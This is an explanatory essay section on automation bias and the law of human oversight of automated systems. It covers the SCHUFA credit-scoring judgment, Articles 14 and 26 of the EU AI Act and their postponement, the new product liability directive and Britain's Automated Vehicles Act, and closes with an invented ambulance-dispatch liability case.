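Explaining a machine's advice does not always stop people from following it when it is wrong. In the pathology experiment, the AI showed the cells it had detected and example images alongside its estimate, but people still abandoned 38 correct calls. The researchers did not test a version without explanations, so the explanations may have prevented other mistakes.

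A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encouraged people to check the advice for themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation can persuade people without giving them anything to check. A list of contrary evidence, like the one in the TADMUS panel, is more useful for checking advice because it shows them reasons the advice might be wrong.

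Designers can also control when people see the advice. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on an AI if they had little time to examine the problem before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly if they had enough time afterwards. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think during a task about healthier meals. People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

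A 30-second wait would have used half of the minute the Patriot crew had before the Tornado shootdown, and it would have achieved little unless the crew had something new to examine. Deciding before seeing the automated advice adds less time if operators would inspect the case anyway, and Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiment suggests that it can work within seconds. It is difficult to apply to an alarm, however, because people learn from the alarm that there is something to decide.

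### Students, simulators and trained crews

Students are cheap to recruit, and results from them can transfer to professionals better than expected. In the early aviation experiments, airline pilots followed false warnings at least as readily as students did. But the pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, and the cadets did better than the public. Years of practice may protect people more if they have learned to judge cases for themselves than if they mostly watched a machine give correct answers.

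Another reason the cadet experiment probably underestimates how much operators in a real command post would follow the advice is that everyone answered before seeing it, and people often stick to an answer they have already given. A Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first. The cadets also didn't have to fear that rejecting the advice would get them killed. Real operators have much more to lose and work in teams with procedures and supervisors, which could make them more careful or just more anxious.

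Experiments also need enough automation failures to measure, so the automation in them is wrong far more often than most equipment in service. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Laboratory results may therefore understate how often people make these errors with a system that has a long record of success.

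If a system makes one serious mistake in 10,000 recommendations and an operator sees 20 recommendations a day, the operator will see a serious mistake about once every 500 working days, or roughly every two years. An afternoon in a simulator cannot reproduce the habits that form between mistakes. Testers could come closer by planting errors in trained crews' ordinary exercises, but only if the errors are so rare that the crews don't expect them.

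## Who is legally responsible: oversight duties and liability rules

When people accept a machine's recommendation nearly every time, a court may have to determine whether the recommendation or the person's approval counts as the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that a credit score can be a decision if lenders rely on it heavily enough. The EU has since passed laws on human oversight of AI and on liability for defective software, but it has postponed the main oversight duties until December 2027 or later.

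### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but called the details and their weighting a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

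Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious enough. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the credit agency SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the third condition, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It concluded that a score with such a determining role was itself a decision.

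The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank could not explain it, because banks generally don't have that information.

Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the result. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that people can demand an explanation of how a system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim.

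### How far the judgment reaches

The GDPR covers personal data, so the reasoning could extend to software that ranks benefit claimants or emergency callers, but not to software that assesses radar tracks or baskets of shares. Sepsis scores are a mixed case. Clinicians reject most alerts, so an alert seldom determines treatment, but a low score might have more influence if staff stop looking for sepsis in patients the software has not flagged.

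Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the judgment also depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU did not set a percentage, and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that it is unclear what "draws strongly" means in practice.

The percentage of recommendations that reviewers follow would be a poor test of oversight on its own. Suppose that 95 of every 100 recommendations are right. Reviewers who approve everything follow all 100, while those who accept the right ones and catch half of the wrong ones still follow 97 or 98. To tell the two groups apart, a court needs to know what reviewers did with the wrong recommendations.

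Other legal tests depend more directly on what the reviewer did. Guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. The test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The requirement to consider all the relevant data is especially hard to meet in urgent decisions, since a reviewer cannot consider a record that the screen does not show.

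The judges saw a gap in legal protection because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations. The gap is smaller when a hospital or dispatch centre runs its own software, because it makes the final decision and can ask its supplier how the software works. In that case, a court might find it more useful to ask whether the human reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

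The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. The text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
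- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output, or not use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

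Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision. Article 14 requires a tool for stopping the system but does not require that anyone have time to use it. A regulator could use the word "effectively" to argue that this time is required, since nobody can effectively oversee a system that allows three seconds for a check that takes thirty seconds.

Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), they warn that makers may treat the duty as merely a requirement to tell users that automation bias exists. Such a notice is unlikely to be enough, since even training about the bias only partly worked in experiments.

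Even in Europe, Article 14 would not have covered most of the systems in the accidents described earlier. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This leaves targeting software to the law of war. Aircraft and cars remain under their own safety laws. Trading algorithms are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although firms have separate duties to control them. Hospital alerts are the main exception, because AI in many medical devices counts as high-risk.

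### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Many of those duties were due to start that August. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
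| Measures to support AI literacy among staff | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The literacy duty used to require organisations to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

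If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. The requirements apply only if the design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. This spares makers the cost of recertifying old designs, but it also discourages them from improving an unsafe screen if the improvement would count as a significant change.

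### A supervisor without time or information

A common objection to these rules is that they require a supervisor without securing the conditions for supervision. An overseer has to notice the output, read the evidence, judge it and act. If these steps take n, r, j and a seconds, oversight is possible only if

n + r + j + a ≤ decision time

The maker affects r through the design of the screen. The deployer affects all four through training and workload. For example, one person watching five systems may not notice a problem in time.

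Laux and Ruschemeier note that Article 14 gives makers the explicit duty concerning automation bias, but deployers control many of its causes, including workload and organisation. They argue that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should also be read as a duty to address the bias. That reading is plausible, though Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias and no court has yet had to apply it.

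The duty will also be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful person can also make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical solution is for experts to give evidence, for example by examining the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Sometimes people also disagree about what the right decision was. In one of their examples, a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent minimum that the maker set for fairness, but the employer might still consider the selection fair.

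A maker may avoid the duty altogether by deciding for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn support into something close to a decision. They want makers who claim this exemption to show that they have considered the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The rules could then change as the evidence does, without a new law. The most rigorous approach would be to test each oversight arrangement with real users, but they expect legislators to find that too costly for every high-risk system. Such testing would be easier to justify if it were limited to urgent decisions, where the overseer has no second chance.

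The legal scholar Ben Green would put the burden on institutions. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an organisation would have to justify using the system and evaluate it, then submit it to democratic review. Institutions would therefore have to consider, before any emergency, whether oversight can work at all. But the process would be slow, and a public body keen to buy a system may judge poorly whether its staff can supervise it.

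A legal minimum review time would be dangerous for some systems. Pilots have only seconds to obey an order from the collision-avoidance system TCAS, and a compulsory pause would cause collisions. Encouraging overseers to intervene more often is also risky because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, people who wrongly reject correct outputs can harm health and safety. A better rule might require the deployer either to show that a typical overseer can complete the check in the available time or to treat the system as automatic and test it to that standard. Similarly, the FDA regulates software for urgent decisions because clinicians lack the time to review it.

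### The moral crumple zone and the case for a named person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This can happen without companies planning it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's examples, attention centred on the operators' mistakes, although their control room had given them confusing and incomplete information.

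Oversight laws could help a company defend itself after an accident. The company can show that it appointed a competent overseer and supplied a stop button, even if neither could have helped.

One argument for assigning responsibility clearly is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. If responsibility is spread across a maker, an employer and several operators, each may assume that somebody else has checked. Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability helps. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. An earlier experiment with airline pilots found no significant effect, perhaps because professional pilots already feel accountable.

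Holding operators accountable can encourage them to check a second instrument. The Tempe driver's guilty plea, for instance, concerned inattention that the driver could have avoided, whatever Uber's own failings. But accountability can't help operators act on information the system never displayed, and blaming them for not having it may only encourage them to reject the machine's advice too often.

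The named person could also be a senior manager rather than the system's operator. British financial rules make named senior managers answerable for the parts of a firm they run. A hospital or dispatch centre could likewise name the executive who sets staffing levels and approves the software.

### Operator, employer or maker

Negligence law compares the operator with a reasonable person in the same position, with the same time and the information that was reasonably available. A well-run negligence case should therefore not hold an operator liable for failing to do the impossible. But hindsight can distort the court's judgment, because it spends days examining a screen that the operator saw for seconds. Operators also rarely have enough money to compensate a badly injured person.

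Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. This is called vicarious liability, and it gets the victim paid, but it depends on finding an employee at fault. If the operator acted reasonably, a victim has to show that the organisation itself was negligent, for example in its training or staffing. A well-known formula by the American judge Learned Hand treats it as negligent to omit a precaution if

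B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm.

Enterprise liability goes further and makes an organisation pay for harm from the typical risks of its activity, without proof of anyone's fault. The case for this rule is that the organisation chooses how many decisions to automate, profits from the speed and can insure itself. But the organisation might have to pay for a defect it could neither see nor repair, unless it can recover the money from the maker.

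The strongest argument for product liability is that the maker can correct a faulty display for every customer at once. But the maker does not control how customers set up or staff the system, and it may never learn that one has failed to connect a database or has put one person in charge of six screens. A rule that made only the maker pay would give that customer little reason to fix either problem.

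Holding only one party liable doesn't give everyone the right incentive. It makes more sense to let the victim claim full compensation from any organisation that contributed to the harm, and have those organisations split the cost according to what each could have prevented. Individual operators should pay, or face prosecution, only for their own serious carelessness.

### The EU's new product liability rules

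The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive originally said "after 9 December", which the EU corrected to "after 8 December" in May 2026.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, which the 1985 rules did not. Makers remain responsible for software updates within their control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

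A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its instructions and how people will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use could include an operator having only ten seconds to read a crowded screen. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as an alarm, courts must also consider any failure to do so.

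The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A victim who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A court can require the maker to present it in an understandable form. Courts must presume that the product was defective if

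- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies to technically complex products. If proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut all these presumptions.

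Postponing the AI Act weakens the second presumption. Once Article 14 applies, a victim could argue that a system without effective oversight violates a mandatory safety rule. Until then, the victim must find another rule that the product violated or prove the defect another way.

The directive also makes the maker liable for the victim's full losses when a defect and a third party's conduct both contribute to an injury. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company's share of the victims' $129 million in losses was 33 per cent. Under the directive, a maker in the same position would owe the victims the full amount, though national law might let it recover part of that from the driver. The maker's liability can still fall if the victims themselves were at fault.

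People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but it does not cover a bank's trading losses. It leaves ordinary negligence to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. About four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, and the law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the victim may have to rely on the old national law or sue the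 state for the delay.

### Britain's protection during a handover

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the supervisor problem by removing the duty to supervise. It applies to vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

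If the vehicle needs the person to take over, it issues a "transition demand", which starts a handover period. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the person to prepare to drive. The vehicle must drive safely throughout the period and deal safely with a person who does not respond. The immunity lasts until the person takes control or the period ends. After that, the person has the legal duties of a driver, even if the vehicle is still driving itself.

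The Act doesn't give the period in seconds. One benchmark is the international rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which normally give drivers at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. That may be enough time to put down a book and take the wheel, but not always to understand a complicated junction. British law on careless driving partly allows for this, because it takes into account the circumstances the driver knew about or could be expected to know about.

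Each vehicle must have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine that company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators, as Cruise did in the United States, can be a crime. An earlier British law, from 2018, makes the vehicle's insurer pay injured victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

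This law divides responsibility more clearly than Article 14 does, because it states when the person's duty to drive begins. It works only if the car can drive itself safely until then. Neither the operator in Tempe nor a driver using Tesla's Autopilot would qualify for immunity, because both have to watch the road.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small pilots of taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no user-in-charge will have the immunity before 2027.

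### An invented case: ten seconds and a missing record

Suppose a public ambulance service starts using a new AI dispatch program in January 2027, in an EU country that has adopted the product liability directive. A woman calls with a headache and numbness in one hand. The program ranks the call as low priority and gives the operator ten seconds to change the ranking before it sends the nearest ambulance elsewhere. The service's database shows that she had surgery on a blood vessel in her brain two weeks earlier. The program received that record but did not display it. The operator accepts the ranking, an ambulance arrives 50 minutes later, and the woman is left with permanent brain damage.

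The operator was probably not negligent. The operator needs about two seconds to notice the ranking, four to read the summary and one to press a button. That leaves three seconds, and opening the patient's record in another program takes 20. The answer would be different if the woman had mentioned the surgery on the phone and the operator had ignored it.

The ranking may count as an automated decision. If operators change only one ranking in 200 and never see the patient's history, their involvement is hard to call meaningful. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on health data, so the service would need a law that authorises them and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must operate before the ten seconds end, because a right to have a person reconsider the ranking is of little use once the ambulance has gone.

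The AI Act would not help her much. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that set priorities for emergency services, but the duties for those uses begin only in December 2027. Because the service bought the program before then, it could have until August 2030 to comply unless the design changes significantly. If Article 14 did apply, the maker would struggle to argue that an operator could interpret a ranking correctly without seeing the record that contradicted it.

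The service may have been negligent itself, because it accepted the ten-second limit and a screen without medical histories. Suppose that it handles 250,000 calls a year, that a missing history contributes to one serious injury in every 50,000, and that each injury costs €2 million. The expected loss is

5 × €2 million = €10 million a year

If adding recent surgery to the screen costs €200,000, omitting it is hard to defend under Hand's formula. National law may still limit claims against a public service.

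Her strongest claim is against the maker. The program is a product, the operator used it as intended, and it did not show the operator a record it already had. She would ask for the logs and the design documents. The maker would owe her nothing if it proved that even a prompt ambulance would not have saved her from brain damage. Otherwise, if her losses were €4 million and the service was 60 per cent to blame, the maker would still owe her the full €4 million and could then try to recover €2.4 million from the service.

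The case against the maker would be weaker if the service had never connected its database to the program. The maker might still be liable if the program didn't show that the history was missing, because the operator could have mistaken an empty field for a clean medical record.

She would normally have three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Even when Article 26 applies, it will require the service to keep its logs for only six months, unless another law or the system's purpose requires a longer period. The directive obliges a maker to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so if the logs no longer existed when she sued, she might be unable to prove what was on the screen.
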